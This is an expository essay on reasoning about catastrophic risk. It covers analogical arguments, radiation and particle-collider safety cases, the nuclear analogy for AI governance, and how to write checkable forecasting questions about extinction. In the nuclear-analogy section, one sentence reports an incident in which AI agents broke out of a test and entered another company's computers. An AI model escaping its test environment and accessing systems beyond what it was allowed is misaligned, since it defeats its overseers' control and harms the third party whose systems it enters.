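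He therefore also considers other species. An average species has about a one in a million chance of dying out each year. But between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago about a third of mammal species disappeared, a rate of roughly one in 100,000 per species per year, and human hunters were probably a major cause. Fossils can supply both rates, but the forecaster has to decide whether humanity now resembles a typical species, which would suggest the first rate, or species that faced a capable new competitor, which would suggest something like the second.

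## When can an analogy replace the missing experiment?

A forecaster who uses the fossil record of other mammals to estimate humanity's risk of extinction is reasoning by analogy. She uses cases she knows about to draw a conclusion about one she doesn't. Physicists reason this way when they judge the safety of a particle collider by what happens in space. Officials do the same when they study the history of the atomic bomb to plan for artificial intelligence.

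People also use analogies to explain what they mean. "A disaster like a nuclear war" gives a listener some idea of an unfamiliar event, but the similarity could be in the number of deaths, how quickly they occur, or the fact that somebody orders the disaster. Even if the speaker says which she means, the comparison gives no reason to think the disaster will happen.

### What makes an analogical argument good?

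An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, called the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The two share some known features, and the source has another, so the target plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures as well.

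Reid's similarities are real, but he didn't show that they have much to do with life. Counting similarities can even mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out three requirements for an argument by analogy in 1966. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The target must not have been shown to lack the source's essential properties or causal relations.

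These requirements exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve shared properties with attraction to pointed metal.

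Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." An analogy without a known mechanism can be good enough to suggest an experiment, because the experiment will expose a mistake. When nobody can run the experiment, the conclusion depends entirely on the analogy, so people should demand a better-understood connection than Franklin had.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy sets two conditions. The source must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, which can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be no critical difference, meaning one that would stop that connection from holding in the target. British case law gives an example. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle. Judges later extended the principle to a firm whose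 careless repairs made a lift collapse, but did not apply it to the case of a workman hurt by a defective crane. The critical difference was that the workman could examine the crane, whereas the manufacturer's duty depended on the customer being unable to examine the drink.

*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria still depend on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical". These words are ambiguous in the general criteria, but their meaning can be clear in a particular argument. Once the judges had said why the manufacturer was liable, anyone could see which differences would matter. The objection is more serious when nobody can state the connection, because then nobody can say which differences are critical.

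### Judging a new risk by ordinary ones

Häfele wanted a way to make decisions when arguments about harm stay inconclusive, a condition he called "hypotheticality". He proposed "embedding", which means judging a new risk against the normal conditions of life.

Häfele's main example is the radiation from nuclear power stations in routine operation. American rules had allowed 170 millirems a year, although plants in practice kept below 5. Two critics, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, calculated how many extra cancers would result if everyone in the country received the legal limit. In Häfele's version of the calculation, one rem causes 120 cancers among a million people, and the effect is proportional to the dose. For 200 million people, 0.17 rem a year then causes 0.17 × 200 × 120, or about 4,000, extra cancers a year. After a long public debate, regulators lowered the limit to 5 millirems,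 which gives 120 extra cancers a year by the same calculation.

Häfele said nobody can justify a figure such as 5 in isolation. He compared it with natural radiation, which averages about 120 millirems a year. Moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains can add about 50, and living in a concrete building adds roughly 20.

The analogy is a good one because a given dose has the same effect on the body whether it came from a reactor or a rock, provided that the radiation is of the same type and reaches the same tissues. If more radiation is never better for people, an extra 5 millirems does no more harm than the extra 20 from a concrete house, whatever the exact relation between dose and harm. This conclusion therefore doesn't require Weinberg's experiment on 8 billion mice.

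The comparison doesn't settle how large the harm is. If harm is proportional to dose, concrete houses would cause 480 cancers a year in a population of 200 million, and the power stations would cause 120. If small doses are harmless, both figures are zero. Häfele pointed out that the evidence came from doses of about 50 rems, ten thousand times as large as 5 millirems.

Some opponents replied that statistics of this kind are inhuman, because people have names. Häfele answered that nobody could name a person such a dose had harmed. But a dose can harm people nobody can identify, so his answer shows only that the number of victims is unknown.

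The comparison does bear on what people should accept. Someone who would move into a concrete house without hesitation can't consistently reject the power station because of its dose alone. But she could still object that she chose the house and benefits from living in it, while people near the power station may have had no choice and may get little benefit. The size of the natural background is even weaker evidence of what people should accept, because nobody decided to accept it.

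Häfele recognised that benefits matter and also compared nuclear power with its alternatives. According to one estimate he cites, sulphur dioxide causes one death for every 100 people who breathe air containing one part per million for a year. At that rate, if 60 million Americans breathed a tenth of that concentration, it would kill 60,000 of them a year. This comparison is more useful for a decision than the one with natural background radiation, because a country can burn coal instead of running reactors but can't switch off the background. But both death tolls rely on extrapolation to low doses.

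He separated two questions: how much damage radiation does, and whether that damage is acceptable. Even if scientists could predict every cancer with certainty, he wrote, people would still have to decide whether to accept them. Deciding to accept a dose of 5 millirems also doesn't establish how many cancers that dose causes.

### Collisions in space

The radiation from a power station has an obvious everyday counterpart, but a new particle collider seems to have none, because physicists build it to create conditions that no laboratory has created before. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, near New York, started in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started in 2008. Both accelerate particles almost to the speed of light and collide them head-on.

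*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways in which people feared particle collisions might cause disaster. First, empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread outwards at the speed of light and make all known forms of life impossible. Second, a collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might pull in nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Third, a collision might create a small black hole that swallowed the planet from inside.

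The main reply starts from cosmic rays, fast particles from space. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with much more energy than any collider can reach. Piet Hut and Martin Rees therefore argued in 1983 that cosmic rays were much more likely to have already destroyed space as we know it than a collider was to do so. The analogy fully meets Bartha's requirement for a clear connection, because what a collision produces depends on the particles and their energy, not on whether it happens in nature or in a collider.

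Physicists had to find out which differences between cosmic-ray and collider collisions were critical. A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and is less likely to interact with other matter. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave the product almost stationary. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass harmlessly through the Moon, while one made in a collider might settle in the Earth. Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how many there can be. The group put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

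Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so the selection effect that complicates the human survival record matters here too. Tegmark and Bostrom accounted for it by considering when planets form. If collisions often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety argument about black holes changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce one. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC could under certain assumptions. CERN responded in a 2003 report that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a predicted process that nobody had confirmed by experiment. The next year a pioneer of the theory questioned it,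 and CERN commissioned further work.

In a 2008 paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a safety argument that does not depend on evaporation alone. If cosmic rays had created stable, electrically charged black holes, the Earth would have stopped them, and it has survived. For a collider to make dangerous black holes when cosmic rays have made only harmless ones, stable black holes would have to lose their charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to capture even neutral black holes, and known stars of both kinds have lasted far longer than they could have if such black holes consumed matter quickly. Black holes that grew more slowly would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet.

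For each critical difference, physicists looked for another natural case in which the difference disappeared, which is how people should deal with such differences. Johnson is more suspicious, because the arguments kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. All five members of the CERN safety group set up in 2007 came from the laboratory's theory division, and one of CERN's leading theorists, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". This doesn't cast doubt on astronomers' estimates of the stars' ages, but it is a reason to want people with no stake in the machine to check the calculations. Such people are hard to find, because half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research.

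### A ceiling on the risk

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected to the conclusions that physicists drew from the survival of the Moon and stars. Such evidence gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. A bound of 1 in 10,000 is compatible both with a true risk of zero, which current theory implies, and with a true risk of 1 in 10,000.

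Wit Busza and fellow physicists reviewed RHIC's safety and used the Moon's survival to derive several bounds on the risk. On their most cautious assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth during the machine's ten-year life could be as high as 1 in 10,000. In the first version of their review, they wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". By contrast, Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that American regulators of private companies often step in at a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

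Kent later suggested how the physicists might have gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would have had practically no chance of surviving. But the number of strangelets falls in proportion to the risk, and the Moon's chance of survival rises very quickly as that number falls:

| Chance that RHIC destroys the Earth | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Chance that the Moon survives |
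|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a risk of 1 in 10, but gives little evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. For 95 per cent confidence, the expected number of strangelets would have to be about three, which would raise the bound to 3 in 10,000. Busza and colleagues later refined their calculation, lowered the bound to about 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the comforting phrase. They also maintained that theoretical arguments alone were enough to exclude a catastrophe, a claim Kent did not try to assess.

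Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake. Their main bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million for ten years of operation, from which they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But if the true risk equalled the bound, the Earth would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

An estimate isn't automatically better than a bound. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance was above three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that could have produced such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up. The report on the danger gave physical reasons why the atmosphere would not burn, but no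 probability.

### How low is low enough?

Kent proposes testing a bound on risk by assuming that the true risk equals it and asking whether the experiment should still go ahead. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 120 deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a CERN safety panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

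The panel leader's view has some merit, since nobody expected 120 people to die. The expected loss leaves out how the deaths are distributed, as Kaplan and Garrick had complained. But Kent uses the expected loss only as a minimum for how bad the risk is. If people are averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. His argument fails only for someone who would prefer a small chance of losing all 6 billion lives to the certain loss of 120.

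Kent used British policy on radioactive waste to decide how low a bound should be. The policy required operators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year, typically for an accident that would kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times as bad, so the equivalent limit is about one in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent then included future generations. If the Earth can support 10 billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, and the limit becomes one in 10²² a year.

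Several people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much weaker standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from large asteroids, which is about one in a billion a year. The test applies embedding to human extinction. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. People may also be able to reduce the natural risk by deflecting asteroids.

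The asteroid test is ten trillion times more permissive than Kent's strictest limit. Physics can't settle this disagreement, because the dispute is about the value of future lives, the benefits of the experiment and who may impose a risk on whom. Kent granted that his figures ignore benefits, and that discoveries from colliders might one day save many lives. His more modest practical proposal is that people should agree on an acceptable bound before anyone designs the experiment, so that nobody chooses the standard to fit the result.

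### When the safety argument is wrong

A very low probability is also hard to believe, because the people who calculate such figures make mistakes. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

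*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall risk is the sum of almost exactly one in a billion, from the case where the argument is sound, and one in a million (one in a thousand times one in a thousand), from the case where it is flawed. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

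A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Mistakes also occur where the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound for RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

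The risk given a flaw is much harder to justify, and the result depends heavily on it. With the chance of a flaw still at one in a thousand, the formula gives:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that "we really have very little idea" how likely the LHC would be to cause a catastrophe if the argument for its safety were flawed. They calculate that if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that probability would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think nobody should assume a value that low without an argument for it.

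A defender of the LHC could reply that most flaws are harmless. Kent's own paper at first misstated one of the RHIC bounds by a factor of two, and correcting the error did not affect his case. For the first five years that RHIC ran, the argument for its safety had a more serious flaw, since it ignored observer selection. When Tegmark and Bostrom accounted for it, their bound was lower than the original. A retraction rate counts mistakes of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how often a mistake hides a catastrophe.

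This reply weakens the one-in-a-million figure, but it doesn't restore the one-in-a-billion figure. That would require showing that the risk is also tiny if the argument fails. Independent arguments can help, because two are much less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. Giddings and Mangano's layered case for the LHC's safety has some of this advantage. But Kent warns that the theoretical and astronomical arguments share assumptions about physics, so one mistake might undermine both.

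Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall risk is still about one in 10 million.

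### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

People have compared AI to electricity, alien contact and dozens of other things, but according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the comparison to nuclear weapons seems to have become the dominant one. In 2025 the American energy secretary called the race to develop AI "Manhattan Project 2". The campaign group ControlAI tells visitors to its *Superintelligent AI* page that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". That phrase could mean that extinction from AI is as likely as extinction from nuclear war, or that it deserves as much attention, and a reader could accept one claim and reject the other.

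The comparison with nuclear weapons can't establish that AI could cause human extinction, because an analogy can only carry over a feature that the original case has. No nuclear war has caused extinction, so that case is as untested as AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The similarities they commonly cite include that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to the balance of power. Aircraft have these features too, and none of them explains how a technology could kill everyone. This doesn't show that the risk from AI is small, but evidence about that risk has to come from AI systems themselves.

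Most of these works draw narrower conclusions about policy, and some of their analogies are much better than others. One analogy compares advanced computer chips to nuclear material. A country can't build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, so governments can limit the spread of weapons by controlling those materials. Some researchers propose controlling advanced chips in the same way, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) replies that AI has no equivalent of uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed, and anyone can copy a finished model.

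Bartha's conditions help show where the nuclear analogy holds. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. A similar constraint applies to training the most powerful AI models as long as that takes large numbers of advanced chips, but not to a model that a company has already released, because copying software uses up no scarce material. The analogy therefore supports using chip controls to delay competitors, which Horowitz and Kahn accept is possible, but not relying on those controls to stop AI from spreading.

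Another proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence. Hatz describes a plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would discourage any country from trying to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. Nuclear deterrence works, if it does, because a country can still retaliate after an attack. A country threatened by a rival's AI project would instead have to discover the project and disable it before it succeeded. We can't learn from the Cold War whether governments could do this reliably, which is the critical question.

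The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, supports a stronger argument. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. Some authors in Hatz's review conclude that a country's rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in its lead. This analogy depends on how governments treat a permanent disadvantage, so the physical differences between bombs and software don't matter. But it is a single case, and the Soviet Union had other reasons for distrust.

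Gibbons finds the comparison useful for thinking about how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She stresses that a bomb does its harm directly, whereas a released model does it later, when people misuse it. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and entered another company's computers, doesn't fit either description, because nobody had released the models for that purpose or ordered the attack.

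Hatz defends the comparison mainly by arguing that it can be useful without close similarity. It provides concepts such as deterrence, offers failed policies as warnings, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. This is a fair defence of using nuclear history as a source of ideas, which is how Franklin used his laboratory. It is less persuasive for warnings, because learning from a failed policy again requires meeting Bartha's conditions: knowing why the policy failed and whether the same cause is present now.

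The nuclear analogy has influenced AI policy proposals beyond the United States. *跨越核技术类比陷阱 (2025)*, a Chinese article whose title describes the analogy as a trap, reports that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wanted governments to draw on nuclear controls to stop an AI arms race. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governments should regulate AI at home before aiming for international frameworks, and they think nuclear history supports this order.

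An international regulator also depends on agreement about the danger. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the consensus behind nuclear controls to the destruction the weapons had caused. Several works in Hatz's review say AI lacks a comparable consensus. Governments created the nuclear agency after they had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Those who want an AI regulator to prevent the first catastrophe will have to persuade governments without such a demonstration.

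## How is a vague question about catastrophe made checkable?

People who warn of a new kind of catastrophe have no past example like Hiroshima to cite, so they rely on forecasts. A forecast describes an event and how likely it is, and listeners can misunderstand either part.

### How likely is "likely"?

In 1951 CIA analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". They had all agreed on the wording, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent. He later proposed a scale that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. "Almost certain", for example, would mean 87 to 99 per cent, according to *Perception of Probability Words*.

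Kent also asked about two dozen NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, to put numbers on such phrases in sample sentences. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018) describes this test. The Mauboussins themselves asked 1,700 members of the public to put numbers on 23 words and phrases. Most people put a "real possibility" between about 20 and 80 per cent, the same spread Kent had found among his colleagues almost seventy years earlier.

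People agree more about the meaning of some probability words than others. In a 2019 survey, mostly of students, the middle half of the answers for "likely" lay between 65 and 75 per cent. (That range leaves out the more extreme half of the answers, so it would look narrower than the Mauboussins' range in any case.) The phrases that people disagree about most tend to contain the word "possibility". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. Of the quiz's 19 phrases, "realistic possibility" produced the most varied answers, although British officials use it to mean 40 to 50 per cent. People also split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" means a higher probability.

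Confusion over vague probability phrases can affect decisions. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the American national security adviser called an invasion a "distinct possibility". *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey in which people's interpretations of that phrase ranged from 21 to 84 per cent. Someone living in Kyiv might reasonably stay if the chance of invasion were 21 per cent but leave if it were 84 per cent.

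### One fear in three wordings

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving numbers, but they also need to define the event clearly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. A third group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years.

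The median answers were 5 per cent, 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The first two can't both be right, because any future in which people lose control of AI and die out is also one in which AI advances cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a 2022 survey had produced the same 5 and 10 per cent for the first two wordings, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Perhaps mentioning loss of control brought to mind a danger that the general wording did not.

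All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 5 per cent may think that people will almost certainly survive but could lose all influence over their future, so a newspaper would be wrong to report her answer as a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard's clarity test is a way to find such problems before anyone answers the question. He imagined a clairvoyant who knows everything that will ever happen, including the result of every measurement, but who won't interpret questions. The event is well defined if she can answer at once, without asking what the questioner means.

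"Will there be a nuclear catastrophe by 2050?" fails immediately. She would have to ask whether a reactor accident like Chernobyl counts, or a bomb that uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. Someone who is worried about nuclear war means neither, and can start by naming the **event**:

> Will nuclear weapons explode outside a test and cause a catastrophe by 2050?

A forecaster who expects another reactor accident and one who expects a war can no longer give the same answer for unrelated reasons. They could still disagree about a single bomb that kills 100,000 people in one city, which some would call a catastrophe and others would not. The next step is to state the **amount of harm**:

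> Will nuclear weapons that explode outside a test kill at least 10 million people by 2050?

"By 2050" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. It's also unclear whether the deadline applies to the explosions or to the deaths. This matters if a war breaks out in December 2049 and most of its victims starve the following year. A **time window** for each removes the dispute:

> Will nuclear weapons that explode outside a test between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2049 kill at least 10 million people by 31 December 2054?

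Two people might still count the deaths differently. Smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war, and ordinary shells and bullets would kill people in the countries that did. The question therefore needs a rule about **cause**:

> Will nuclear weapons that explode outside a test between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2049 kill at least 10 million people by 31 December 2054? The total includes deaths from blast, fire, radiation and any resulting famine or disease, but not deaths from other weapons.

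This settles that the famine counts, but it gives the clairvoyant a new difficulty. She knows exactly who will starve. She doesn't know who would have starved anyway if nobody had used the bombs, because that never happens. The questioner could count only blast, fire and radiation, but that might leave out most of the victims. The alternative is to accept somebody's estimate, which means naming a **source of data**. The choice of source can decide the answer, as it did for COVID-19, which killed more than 10 million people according to the World Health Organization (WHO) but not according to governments' own reports. With the WHO as the source, the question becomes:

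> Will nuclear weapons that explode outside a test between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2049 kill at least 10 million people by 31 December 2054? The count includes deaths from blast, fire, radiation and any resulting famine or disease, but not deaths from other weapons. The answer will be based on the latest estimate that the WHO has published by 31 December 2056.

The WHO might publish a range, such as 8 to 14 million, or it might not survive the war. An **arbiter** can deal with both cases:

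> Will nuclear weapons that explode other than in a test between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2049 kill at least 10 million people by 31 December 2054? The count includes deaths from blast, fire, radiation and any resulting famine or disease, but not deaths from other weapons. The answer follows the central figure in the latest estimate the WHO has published by 31 December 2056. If there is no such figure, three judges named in advance decide by majority.

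The clairvoyant can now answer just by reading a report or watching three judges vote. But the answer depends partly on the WHO and the judges. If the WHO's estimate is badly wrong, the official answer will be wrong too, and forecasters have to allow for that possibility.

A question can also name an arbiter and leave its vague term undefined. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave the probability that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Bostrom's word will settle the question, but two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 may still disagree about whether he will call it artificial general intelligence.

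Written rules like these are called resolution criteria, and even careful ones sometimes fail. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus, a website where people write and answer forecasting questions, has had to annul about 8 per cent of its questions. They had AI agents write 14,073 questions, then used other agents to remove duplicates and any that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to check, which left 1,499. A human forecaster examined 100 of these and found three that had to be annulled because data was missing. For one, a shutdown of the American government had stopped the data collection, and for the other two, the named sources did not publish the required figures.

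Those questions concerned events within about three months, when most offices were open. A nuclear war would interrupt official statistics far more than a government shutdown does, so a question about nuclear war needs a second source and an arbiter more than most questions do.

### A tournament with fixed definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute included the Bostrom question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Tastylive's *Fight Club* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were experts on long-run risks to humanity. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-run questions. The participants made their own forecasts, explained them, argued in teams and revised their answers.

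Everyone used the same definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median answers, taken mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar. The experts in the first two rows are the 30 or so who specialised in AI, and those in the last row come from every field.

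| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05 per cent | 20 per cent |

The two groups might have differed mainly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. A survey after the tournament allows a rough check, because participants gave the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' figure had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. Timing therefore explains only a little of the gap. (The survey said simply "human extinction", without the rule about 5,000 people, so the wording changed slightly as well.)

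Most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do. Some participants argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Others replied that it could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once. Both sides knew what "fewer than 5,000 people" meant, so the definition could rule out a misunderstanding, but it couldn't settle which side was right.

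Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that forecasters who disagreed did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded good arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

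A clear question can still get an answer that is hard to defend. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. By Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Most of the seven probably meant "too small to bother with", which is vague in the same way as "unlikely".

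### How the short-term forecasts fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three written tests of AI, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

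The experts could still be wrong about extinction. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. As individuals, they also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

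The institute had hoped to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. So far, accuracy on the 38 questions has had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-run risk, and therefore gives no reason to trust one side's extinction forecasts over the other's. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

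When one scale covers many kinds of harm, its definitions can be less uniform than they look. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in the last months of 2025.

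For each risk in their own area of knowledge, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible and minor | Less than "substantial" | Less than "substantial" |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

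The top level also included harms not defined by a number, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more.

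These figures are much higher than the tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which were 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 0.35 per cent among experts. But the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million deaths, is 800 times the Delphi threshold of a million. If disasters become rarer in proportion to their death toll, a 21.5 per cent chance of a million deaths corresponds to about a 0.03 per cent chance of 800 million, which is between the tournament's two medians. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow that pattern, but if they did, the different thresholds alone could produce a gap this large.

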